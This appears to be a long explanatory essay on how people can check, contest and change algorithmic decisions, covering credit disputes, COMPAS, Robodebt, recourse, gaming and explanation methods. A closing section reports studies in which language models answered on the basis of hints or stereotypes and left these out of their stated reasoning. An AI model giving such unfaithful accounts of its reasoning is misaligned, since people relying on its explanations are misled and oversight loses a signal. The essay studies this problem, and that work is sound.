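The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) covers more than 4.6 million complaints that the agency sent to the three bureaus between January 2024 and June 2025. About 52 percent were about incorrect information or a failed investigation and came from people who said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. When the bureaus checked their own records, Experian confirmed an earlier dispute about as often as customers reported one, or more often, while Equifax did so in roughly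 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent. Customers reported earlier disputes at similar rates for all three, so the gap probably has more to do with how the bureaus keep or search their records than with the customers.

ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in the customer's favour in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's showed no similar decline.

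One of the people behind these numbers is Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado. Her credit score dropped by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB in June 2025, and all three bureaus answered that they had verified the debt as hers. In December she mailed another dispute with probably the strongest documentation she could offer, a letter from the loan's account manager stating that she was not responsible. TransUnion sent back a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion would not comment on her case but told ProPublica that it cannot change information without sufficient documentation and clear instructions from the consumer.

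The bureaus blame much of the rise in complaints on credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. The CFPB gave this explanation some support in June 2026, when it changed its complaint portal, citing abuse by such companies and by social media influencers (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). If more complaints are baseless, a smaller share should succeed even if the bureaus work as carefully as before.

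This doesn't explain Equifax, though, which presumably received many of the same baseless complaints. Equifax had signed a legally binding agreement with the CFPB in January 2025 to improve its handling of disputes. The following month the Trump administration began to dismantle the agency, which dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion and froze investigations. Three companies are too few to establish the cause, and TransUnion also changed how it processes complaints from third parties. But the pattern suggests that a right to correct one's data depends heavily on whether a regulator enforces it.

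### Recorded facts and inferences

Most of these disputes concern *recorded facts*, meaning things a document could settle, such as whether a payment arrived or when someone moved house. An *inference* is a conclusion that a person or program draws from facts like these, such as "likely to default". An affected person would spot an error in a recorded fact at once, but she has much less to go on when she disputes an inference, because she may know every fact behind it and still not know how it was reached.

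Whether someone owes a debt can appear in a credit file as a plain fact, but it may depend on how a court would read a contract. Some federal courts have held that bureaus are not liable for such entries if the dispute is "legal" or the error is not "objective and verifiable". This is understandable, since a credit bureau cannot hold a trial. The National Consumer Law Center replies that the statute already requires bureaus to delete information that nobody can verify, and argues that the courts have moved the burden of proof from bureaus to consumers. It cites a Florida case in which a thief pleaded guilty to identity theft and fraud, yet the bureau and the lender kept the resulting debt on the victim's report and the court absolved them.

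In Glenn Rodríguez's case, someone had recorded an inference as a fact. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer who defended criminal cases in New York, tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Rodríguez was sixteen when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery in which an employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had taken college classes in prison, trained service dogs for wounded veterans and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing, among other things, his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

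Rodríguez found that the prison employee who filled in his assessment had ticked "yes" on question 19: "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The assessment already included his official disciplinary record as a separate input. Question 19 asked for the employee's opinion, so no document could show that the answer was false. He could only point out that the opinion was hard to reconcile with a disciplinary record that had been clean for ten years.

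He also needed to know whether the answer affected his score, but the vendor kept the weights secret. So he compared his results with those of other prisoners, much as the Vienna expert had wanted CK to compare her score with other people's. One man's assessment matched his except for question 19. Another man's answer to that question changed from "yes" to "no" when he was reassessed, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

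Wexler's two accounts differ on how much this proved. In The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), she wrote that without the weights, Rodríguez could not explain the error's effect or persuade anyone to correct it. The comparisons in her longer account are strong evidence that question 19 could substantially change a score, but they do not show how much it raised his. A secret formula might weigh the same answer differently depending on a prisoner's age or record, and Rodríguez could not recompute his own score.

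He did persuade the prison's rehabilitation coordinator, who wrote to him in September 2016 that the answer should be changed and that the original assessment should not go before the board again. But nobody carried out a new assessment. He filed a formal grievance and went back to the board in January 2017 with the same high score. This time the board granted him parole, mentioning his youth at the time of the crime, and he left prison in May. The board was evidently willing to grant parole despite the high score, so it is hard to tell whether a corrected score would have freed him six months earlier.

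### Other people's data

From 2011, Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the statewide average. A private company, SAS, computed the scores with secret software, so teachers could not check them, however much evidence they had about themselves. The district then set a goal of retaining no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and nine teachers and their union sued.

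Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly under its own method, from the right data and with working software. He treated whether such a score measures good teaching as a separate question. The teachers could not verify accuracy even in this narrow sense. They received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, and the district conceded that no one could replicate a score from this information. The teachers' expert could not replicate the scores either, despite having far more access to the computer code. The district never checked the scores it received from SAS.

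If a teacher did find an error, the district would not promptly correct it. It explained that changing one teacher's information meant paying to rerun the analysis for the entire district, which could change everyone else's results. In an invented example, three teachers' classes improve by 4, 6 and 8 points. The average is 6, so the teachers score −2, 0 and +2. If the first class turns out to have improved by 7 points, the average rises to 7 and the scores become 0, −1 and +1. The other two teachers each lose a point, although their own records haven't changed.

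With thousands of teachers, one correction would usually move the average very little. But the district sorted scores into bands, so a tiny shift could matter to a teacher near a cutoff. A score of −1.99 meant "below" average growth and −2.01 meant "well below". Smith concluded that a teacher could not confirm her score without the data behind all the others. Showing her that data would conflict with the privacy of the many other students whose test results it includes.

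Smith compared the case to one in which the government dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. Smith allowed the teachers' claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure to proceed, but rejected their other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. He wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores to decide who kept their job. The district settled in October 2017. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to a union press release in Ravitch (2017), *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*.

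A model trained on past cases can also misjudge a person because of errors in other people's records. A lender might train a model on old loans, each labeled to show whether the borrower defaulted. Suppose 1,000 of those borrowers had missed a payment and 200 of them later defaulted, but the records wrongly label another 50 as defaulters because of identity theft. The model learns that a missed payment goes with a 25 percent risk of default when the true figure is 20 percent. Every later applicant with a missed payment will look riskier than she is. She could check every line of her own file and find nothing wrong, and the 50 people with false labels may never have dealt with the lender. Only an auditor with access to the training data could find this error.

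### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from a pilot in 2015 until 2019, asked hundreds of thousands of people to check data that were often accurate. It compared the fortnightly income that people had reported while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. If the two did not seem to match, the welfare agency asked the person to confirm or explain the figures. If the person did not reply, or could not give details of what they had earned each fortnight, the software spread their annual income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

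A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She correctly reports no income while claiming, and her tax record correctly shows A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this total by 26, treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, and calculates that her benefit should have been A$100 a fortnight. It bills her for the A$400 difference over 13 fortnights, or A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

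The tax figure is correct, so asking her to check it will not uncover the mistake, which is the inference that she earned the same amount all year. To rebut that inference she needs payslips or bank records, perhaps for work she did several years ago for an employer that no longer exists. Before Robodebt, government staff had often obtained such evidence from employers. The French law of 1978 required the organisation to prove that disputed data was correct in most cases, whereas under Robodebt the government in effect presumed the debt and left the person to disprove it.

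In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, which an annual average could not establish by itself. Government lawyers had raised doubts about the legality of the averaging method in 2014, before the scheme began. The Commission estimated that the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

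In a class action settled in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of those who paid presumably assumed that the computer was right, and others may have known it was wrong but had no payslips to prove it.

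## Data that people can change, honestly or not

Many people whom an algorithm turns down have no error to correct, because their data are true, the organisation applied its stated rule, and the score is right. They want to know what to change before they apply again. In lending, a good answer can help them become better borrowers, but it can also help other applicants appear more creditworthy than they are.

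The answer depends on which data a person can change. *Actionable* data are inputs she can alter by her own efforts, such as her income, savings or number of credit cards, but not her age. Some inputs can change in only one direction. People can gain a doctorate but not lose it, and the loan applicant's years at her address go up by one a year while she stays there. If she really missed the payment, it will stay on her record unless the lender decides to ignore old missed payments.

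### Explanations that name a different outcome

The counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case resembles the kind that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that would have led to approval, with everything else held constant. A lender can give this explanation without disclosing its model's inner workings, which helps protect trade secrets.

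Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. The explanations help people contest a decision mainly by showing those with tens of thousands of records on file which ones to check first.

Getting a better decision next time is a harder problem, because the smallest change on paper may be one that she cannot make. *Recourse* is a set of changes open to a person that would turn a refusal into an approval. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the search for it into an optimisation problem:

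minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the person's data, a is a list of changes to them, f is the model, and A(x) is the set of changes that this person could make. The solution is either the easiest change that leads to approval or a proof that no allowed change does.

### Solving the problem for the loan applicant

For the loan applicant, x lists her income in thousands of euros, her missed payments and her years at the address, so x = (42, 1, 3). She is five points short of approval. The missed payment cannot change. Every extra 1,000 euros of income adds a point, and so does every extra year at the address, which leaves one condition:

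extra income in thousands of euros + extra years ≥ 5

She can earn 5,000 euros more, stay for five more years, or combine the two, such as 3,000 euros and two years. These are equivalent in the formula, so the choice between them depends on the cost function. If she finds waiting a year as hard as earning an extra 500 euros, waiting five years is as hard as earning an extra 2,500, and she should wait. If she finds waiting a year as hard as earning an extra 5,000 euros, because she wants to buy a flat now, she should look for more income.

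The lender does not know which of these describes her. Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring changes in percentiles, or the share of other people she would overtake. One of their cost functions counts only the largest shift in any input. If earning 47,000 euros would take her past 12 percent of applicants and eight years at one address would take her past 35 percent, the function gives the raise a value of 0.12 and the wait 0.35. Combining a 4,000-euro raise with a one-year wait would give a slightly lower value, about 0.10, if the percentiles rise evenly. Unless an expert adjusts the function, this method treats overtaking 10 percent of people as equally hard for every input.

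For some people there is no solution. Another applicant with the same income and address has six missed payments, so he scores 5. Even with 20,000 euros more income and ten more years at the address, he would reach only 35. If nobody could realistically manage more than that, the model offers him no recourse. The proof is only as reliable as these limits, so Ustun and colleagues recommend setting them loosely and then looking for people whose easiest option is absurdly hard. Their method also works only for models that add up weighted inputs, as the lender's does. For more complex models, an approximation may find a workable change, but it cannot prove that none exists.

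Publishing a formula does not guarantee that people can change its decision, and small design choices can prevent them from doing so. Ustun and colleagues trained models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. Making the model use fewer inputs hardly affected its error rate, but it left some people with no way to win approval and raised the median difficulty score for the others from 0.20 to 0.39. They traced the problem to an input that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted on a loan. A lender could instead record whether someone defaulted *recently*, so that people with older defaults could regain a chance of approval.

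In another experiment, they left everyone under 35 out of the training data to reflect that lenders have fewer records on young adults. Under the resulting model, the median young adult who was refused had to move some input by at least 66 percentiles to win approval. Under a model trained on everyone, the figure was 14, a difference nobody could have found by reading a single refusal letter.

### A change in the data is not an action

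A person who wants to increase her income to 47,000 euros has to ask for a raise, work longer hours or find another job, and each of these can affect other data about her. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that someone who changes jobs for a higher salary also resets her length of employment, which many lenders consider.

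The invented lender's formula has the same problem. Suppose the applicant learns from a letter that she needs an income of 47,000 euros, and finds a job in another city that pays exactly that. She moves, so her years at the address drop from three to zero. Her new score is 20 + 47 − 10 + 0 = 57, and the lender refuses her again. The letter was accurate about the formula but left out that moving would lower her score. If she had waited two years for a raise of 3,000 euros in her old job, she would have got the loan.

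The side effects of a change can also make approval easier to get than the explanation suggests. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) describe a person with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000, and his total is $200,000. Under a standard counterfactual explanation, he would need to earn $100,000 or save another $5,000. But if people in his position save 30 percent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to his balance. His total is then $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so he can get the loan with less than half the raise given in the explanation.

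Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the easiest action instead of the smallest change in the data. This approach, called *causal recourse*, requires a model of how each input affects the others. Such a model is hard for a lender to build, since it may know that its customers save 30 percent on average but not whether a particular customer is supporting a sick parent. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues that even advice that respects these causal links may be unworkable for a particular person, and adds hard and soft individual constraints to the search.

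To learn about these constraints, the lender would have to ask about people's health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because advice meant to give people more control over their lives would require them to give up some privacy. They also worry that when several changes would lead to approval, the lender could choose which to mention based on its own interests. It could steer a customer towards a high-interest loan without telling her what she would need for a cheaper one. Giving people several options, or a tool to try out different figures, would reduce this power, but lenders may resist because it would also gradually reveal the model.

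### Advice that stops being true

Following even good advice takes time, and lenders regularly retrain their models, so an applicant who spends two years raising her income may find that the requirements have changed. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could commit by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. This would protect the applicant from changes in the model, but the lender would bear the risk if, for example, a recession made its old terms too generous.

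The applicant may also have changed in ways that the data do not show. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, criticise earlier methods for treating her as the same person with one number altered, when her unmeasured circumstances may be different by the time the lender makes a second decision. They propose estimating the effects of recourse from records of the same people before and after they acted.

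The advice itself can also cause the rule to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses a model to choose candidates for programming jobs. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a busy account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A master's degree teaches people to program, but a busy account is only a sign that they can, and software can produce the activity automatically. If the company tells rejected candidates to be more active on GitHub and many do, activity no longer distinguishes good programmers from bad ones. The next version of the model gives it no weight, and the company rejects the same people again.

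König and colleagues tested this in simulations, including one based on college admissions data in which a model predicted students' first-year grades. Some simulated applicants followed standard counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, and others followed advice that recommended only changes that would make them better qualified. After retraining, the first group's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 percent in the college test, while the second group's did not fall in any test. The researchers had deliberately made the superficial change easier than the real one, which made the test hard for the standard methods. The setup is still plausible, since faking activity on GitHub is easier than getting a degree.

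People who follow the advice can still lose out to other applicants, even if the scoring formula stays the same. Suppose a lender has money for four loans and receives eight applications, with scores of 75, 70, 66, 60, 58, 57, 55 and 40. It approves the top four and tells the next three that they needed 60. All three raise their scores to 60 and reapply. The lender still has money for only four loans, so four people with a score of 60 now compete for the last one, including the person who got it before.

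Jabbari (2026) simulated this problem in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, using four real datasets and two artificial ones. People told to reach the old cutoff spent effort but barely improved their chances compared with doing nothing. Higher targets improved their chances more but required more effort. Advising some people not to try also helped. In one artificial population, this cut the average effort by a third, while the share of refused applicants who later succeeded fell only from 14.4 to 13.9 percent.

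This may be sensible on average, but people who receive no advice might disagree. Jabbari's method did not include a requirement to treat men and women equally. In a test on income data, it advised 84 percent of the eligible men to make changes but only 67 percent of the eligible women. The men's chance of success rose by about 23 percentage points and the women's by 11.

### Whether recourse makes decisions more accurate

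*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows that recourse can lead a lender to make more mistakes even when it truly makes applicants more likely to repay. Suppose 100 refused applicants each have a 10 percent chance of repaying. By refusing them all, the lender makes about ten mistakes, because about ten would have repaid. Now suppose all 100 follow advice that brings them exactly to the cutoff, where the chance of repaying is 50 percent. The lender approves them all and makes about 50 mistakes, because about 50 default.

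This happens because an accurate model's predictions are most certain for people far from its cutoff and least certain for people right at it. People who make the easiest change end up at the cutoff. In an artificial example, Fokkema and colleagues calculate that the error rate rises from about 10 to 31 percent. If people change their data without becoming more likely to repay, it rises to 50 percent.

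Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and that researchers should rethink it. They show that better-qualified applicants do not guarantee better decisions, but their conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. First, the error rate does not reflect the benefit to the 50 people who now have loans they can repay, although the other 50 have defaulted and may be worse off than if they had been refused. Second, the proof assumes a cutoff at even odds, and a lender that approved people with a 50 percent chance of repaying would soon go bankrupt. With a cutoff at 95 percent, the same 100 people would produce about five mistakes after recourse, which is fewer than before. In the experiments on real data, errors usually rose, with some exceptions. Estimates for one credit dataset suggested a fall but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

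A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also raise its cutoff in advance. Fokkema and colleagues show that it may then approve exactly the people it would have approved anyway, but require some of them to improve their finances first. The lender benefits because defaults fall, while applicants have to do more to get the same loans.

### Complying with a rule and objecting to it

All this advice takes the rule for granted. The hospital patient from the first section could earn another 5,000 euros and get her loan without anyone asking whether a payment she missed while ill should count against her.

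A Finnish credit applicant learned that the lender would have approved him if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The explanation could not help him improve his application, since he could change neither his sex nor his mother tongue, but it gave him excellent grounds for an objection because those were the facts the lender had least justification for using. According to PPC Land, his case set off a wider debate about algorithmic discrimination and credit scores in general.

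A program designed to find recourse would not have shown him this. Ustun and colleagues' method excludes fixed traits from the allowed changes, which is right if the aim is to help people get approved. It might have correctly shown that the man would be approved if he borrowed less or earned more. But Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations of this kind can conceal that a decision largely depended on a trait such as race, and lead people to believe that the outcome was under their control. Someone deciding whether to object needs a search that includes fixed traits.

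American credit law is closer to this second kind of search. A lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons in an adverse action notice, and the official interpretation suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. She may well be unable to change these. The notice can also be extremely vague. It may list "length of residence" without stating whether she had lived there for too short a time, so it often gives her too little information to improve her application or challenge the decision.

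A single counterfactual explanation is also little evidence of how a lender treats other applicants. The Finnish applicant learned that his sex changed his result, but not how many other men the lender refused for the same reason. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactual explanations do not provide the statistical evidence needed to test for bias. As a partial remedy, Ustun and colleagues suggest listing every combination of inputs that would reverse a decision. If 15 of 16 combinations involve something the law forbids, the person has grounds to challenge the model itself.

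### Gaming

Organisations often justify keeping their rules secret by saying that people would otherwise game them. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as strategic behaviour that is bad for society and wins people outcomes they do not deserve. An applicant who forges a payslip is gaming the lender's rule. So is one who tries to raise his score by opening credit card accounts he will never use, even though all his data are true. A person who pays off her debts because she knows they count against her is not gaming, and neither is one who uses her knowledge of the rule to avoid an unjustified refusal.

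The line between honest and dishonest changes is less clear when the organisation recommends the change. A candidate who uploads more code because a company told her to may improve her score without becoming a better programmer, but she has done nothing dishonest. Fokkema and colleagues avoid the word "gaming" for this reason. The effect on accuracy is still the same for the company as if she had acted dishonestly.

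Computer scientists study such behaviour under the name *strategic classification*, after a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. In the basic model, the lender moves first by announcing its rule. Each applicant with true data x then presents the data x′ that give the largest value of

benefit of the decision at x′ − cost of changing x into x′

Suppose a loan is worth 1,000 euros to every applicant and each fake point added to a score costs 100 euros, so nobody will fake more than ten points. With a cutoff of 60, everyone with a true score of at least 50 gets a loan. A lender that foresees this raises the cutoff to 70, which only people with a true score of at least 60 can reach. This restores the lender's original decisions, but people with true scores between 60 and 69 have to pay for fake points they should not need, and an honest applicant with a true score of 65 is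 refused.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this model in which people weigh a gradual gain in score against the rising effort of changing their inputs. With a single input of weight w, a change of size a gains w × a points and takes k × a² in effort. The person stops when a slightly larger change would take as much extra effort as it would add in points, which happens at a = w / (2k). Doubling an input's weight therefore doubles the amount by which people change it, whether or not the change makes them more likely to repay.

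Lenders may be able to discourage gaming without secrecy by putting more weight on inputs that affect repayment and less on inputs that are only correlated with it. Avasarala and colleagues model how each action changes both the data and the person's true qualifications, and retrain the predictor until it is stable. On real and partly simulated credit data, the resulting models gave people less reason to manipulate irrelevant inputs. However, few lenders have the good causal model that this method requires.

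### Colombia's poverty score

The best-known evidence of gaming after a disclosure comes from Colombia. From the 1990s, the government used a poverty score, calculated from household interviews, to decide who qualified for subsidised health insurance and other benefits. Households below a cutoff were eligible. If everyone answers truthfully, about as many households should score just below the cutoff as just above it. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, found that around the time local officials received the formula, many more households began to score just below the cutoff than just above it.

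This is strong evidence that knowing the formula made manipulation possible, because officials could not have aimed so precisely at the cutoff without it. But the formula was disclosed to the officials who ran the survey, and they are the main suspects. The jump was larger in places with close mayoral elections, which suggests that some politicians were trading benefits for votes. Poor households had much less control over what an interviewer wrote down. Secrecy hadn't kept politics out of the system either, since some local politicians had timed the interviews around elections before the formula was disclosed.

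The lesson for transparency depends on who receives the formula and who enters the data, and in Colombia these were the same people. If the government had published the formula to everyone and sent independent inspectors to a random sample of homes, households could have checked their own scores, and officials who manipulated the data would have been more likely to get caught. Nobody tested that arrangement, so it is hard to know how much manipulation would have remained.

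### When openness helps the organisation

Cofone and Strandburg argued in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that few disclosures make gaming possible. They asked how closely the inputs track what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can alter those inputs, and whether the alterations would lead to wrong decisions. By these criteria, the invented lender faces fairly little risk of gaming. An applicant cannot erase a genuine missed payment, and the lender can check her income against payslips and her address against a public register. If she actually earns more, she is probably more likely to repay. Publishing a preferred number of social media contacts would be far riskier.

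Secrecy can also make a model less accurate, because people who do not know a rule still try to satisfy it, using rumours and their friends' results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) compares the errors of an open rule designed to withstand gaming with those of a secret one. In the example with the fake points, the lender has raised its cutoff to 70 because it expects people to add up to ten points. If it keeps the cutoff secret and applicants believe that it is 65, someone with a true score of 62 will add only three points, and the lender will refuse a person it meant to approve.

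Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a mathematical model in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*. In the model, a firm that reveals its algorithm can sometimes predict better than one that hides it, even when gaming takes little effort, because openness encourages people to invest in the qualities the firm wants. The usual objection to disclosure therefore does not always hold. However, the model does not show how often real firms would benefit, and the Colombian case suggests that some would not.

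The Dutch authority's draft lets an organisation limit an explanation if it can demonstrate a concrete risk of manipulation, but the organisation must still explain as much as possible. The invented lender would struggle to demonstrate such a risk for missed payments, because it gets those records from a credit bureau. It would have a better case if it also gave points for monthly spending that applicants reported themselves and nobody checked, although checking those figures might be better than limiting the explanation.

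## What an explanation proves about a decision

A refused applicant who wants to improve her data or contest the decision relies on the reasons in the refusal letter. The third premise of the practical argument is that these reasons are true and bear on whether the decision is right. Either part of this premise can be false on its own, because a lender can give a false reason for a sound refusal or a true reason for a bad one.

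A *faithful explanation* names the factors that actually produced the output. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the output, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. Anyone who has the invented lender's formula can check for both faults. For a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, organisations usually use post-hoc methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known.

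### How LIME and SHAP assign weights

Both methods treat the model as a black box. They alter a person's data, run the model again, and use the changes in its output to give each input a positive or negative weight.

LIME produces many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies that closely resemble her real file, and reports the weights in that sum as the explanation.

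SHAP compares an applicant with a reference applicant. It replaces the reference applicant's data with hers, one input at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The order of the replacements can matter, so SHAP averages each input's effect over the possible orders. These averages, which game theorists call *Shapley values*, add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores.

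Suppose the invented lender deducts 10 extra points from anyone who has a missed payment and earns less than 45,000 euros. The applicant has one missed payment and earns 42,000 euros, and so loses the points. A reference applicant with no missed payments and an income of 50,000 euros does not. If SHAP starts from the reference applicant and adds the missed payment first, the score drops only when it then lowers the income, so it attributes all 10 points to income. In the reverse order, it attributes them all to the missed payment. SHAP averages the two orders and attributes 5 points to each factor.

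LIME may divide the 10-point deduction differently. If its copies all have incomes between 40,000 and 44,000 euros, only the missed payment affects the deduction, so LIME attributes all 10 points to it. With a wider range of incomes, LIME attributes some of the points to income. Nothing in the lender's rule settles which division is right. The lender deducts 10 points when both conditions hold, and how much of that is "due to" income depends on a convention.

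The choice of reference applicant matters even for the lender's original formula, which has no such combined condition. Compared with someone who earns 45,000 euros, has never missed a payment and has lived at one address for six years, the applicant is 16 points behind: 3 for income, 10 for the missed payment and 3 for her address. Compared with someone the lender only just approved, who earns 49,000 euros, has one missed payment and moved in a year ago, she is 5 points behind, because she loses 7 for income and gains 2 for her address. The main reason for her lower score is the missed payment in the first comparison and her income in the second. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proposes comparing refused applicants with several who passed and averaging the results, which is sensible but still requires someone to choose whom to include.

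### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanation methods disagree in practice. They applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to the same models. One model was a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants with COMPAS scores. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in partly opposite orders for the same defendant. The methods tended to disagree more on a credit dataset with twenty inputs.

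Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had encountered conflicting explanations of the same decision at work. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey, 86 percent of responses described either an arbitrary way of choosing between explanations, such as trusting a favourite method, or no way at all.

Explanation methods can agree on which inputs matter but disagree on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, the methods SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but SHAP ranked LIME's top input eleventh. A refusal letter giving only the main reason would have depended on the method used. Other changes in an explanation matter less. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped people's ages into bands without changing the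 classifier. Depending on the test, SHAP weights changed substantially in 45 to 94 percent of cases without any change in the decision. But the ranking of inputs barely changed, so a letter listing the top three would have stayed the same.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that disagreement between explanation methods, a nuisance for engineers, becomes a much bigger problem when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. A company debugging its own model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a customer would prefer one that she cannot use against it. The bank also chooses the model, the method, its settings and the reference group. The paper reports more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a standard credit dataset,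 so the bank could pick the least awkward one without writing anything false.

Bordt and colleagues also claim that a complex model has no unique true reason for its decision. They are right about weights, as the 10-point deduction shows, but some explanations are still false. If a model doesn't use age and the letter gives the applicant's age as the reason, the letter is false under any convention. They advise an examiner who can run the model to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, which is sound advice either way.

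### Hiding a forbidden factor

A provider can also rig a model so that LIME and SHAP give false explanations. Both methods rely heavily on altered copies of a file, many of them unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a program to tell such copies from real files and built a two-part model around it. If the program classified a defendant's file as real, the model decided by race alone; otherwise it used a harmless input. As a result, LIME and SHAP mostly described the harmless part.

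On the COMPAS data, LIME ranked a meaningless, made-up input first for every defendant in the test set, although the model judged all of them by race. SHAP was harder to fool. It ranked another input above race for 84 percent of defendants, and in that test the rigged model followed its racist rule in only 91 percent of real cases. Anyone who read the code would notice the trick. Changing only the race in a real file might also expose it, because the altered file can still be realistic enough for the model to apply its racist rule.

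A refused applicant usually sees only her own file and result. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that she cannot detect a false explanation from these alone. It compares the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but gives a different reason.

A dishonest provider can use a forbidden factor to decide an applicant's case, then find a lawful rule that gives the same result and present that rule as the explanation. Every lawful rule that refuses her has an exact opposite that approves her, so half of all possible lawful rules fit whatever the provider decided. The explanation matches her data and her result, and she has nothing else to check it against.

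Two people can detect a false explanation by comparing what they were told. If the bouncer says he refused someone for wearing white shoes and then admits someone else in white shoes, the first explanation was false. More generally, if two people have the same lawful data but get different results, a forbidden factor must have affected the decision. Finding such a pair can take many comparisons. Le Merrer and Trédan trained models on the records of German credit customers and treated employment, sex, age and foreign status as forbidden factors. When they swapped all four details between customers, the decision changed in about 4 percent of cases. At that rate, a customer would need more than a hundred swaps to have a 99 percent chance of finding a changed decision.

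The Vienna expert's request for other customers' scores would help against this kind of deception. Scores are more useful than yes-or-no decisions because a hidden factor can move a score without changing the decision. The proof shows that a single plausible letter is no evidence of honesty. It does not show that lenders often lie, and a lender that lies risks exposure by its own staff.

### What language models leave out

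A language model can give false reasons for a decision even when no one has rigged it to do so. The Dutch data protection authority rules out relying on such self-explanations, and a good deal of experimental evidence supports that position.

Researchers often test a model by adding a hint to a question. If the answer changes to the one in the hint, they check whether the model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that models often gave answers based on stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotyped trait. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues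 still found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 percent. Both models have long since been superseded.

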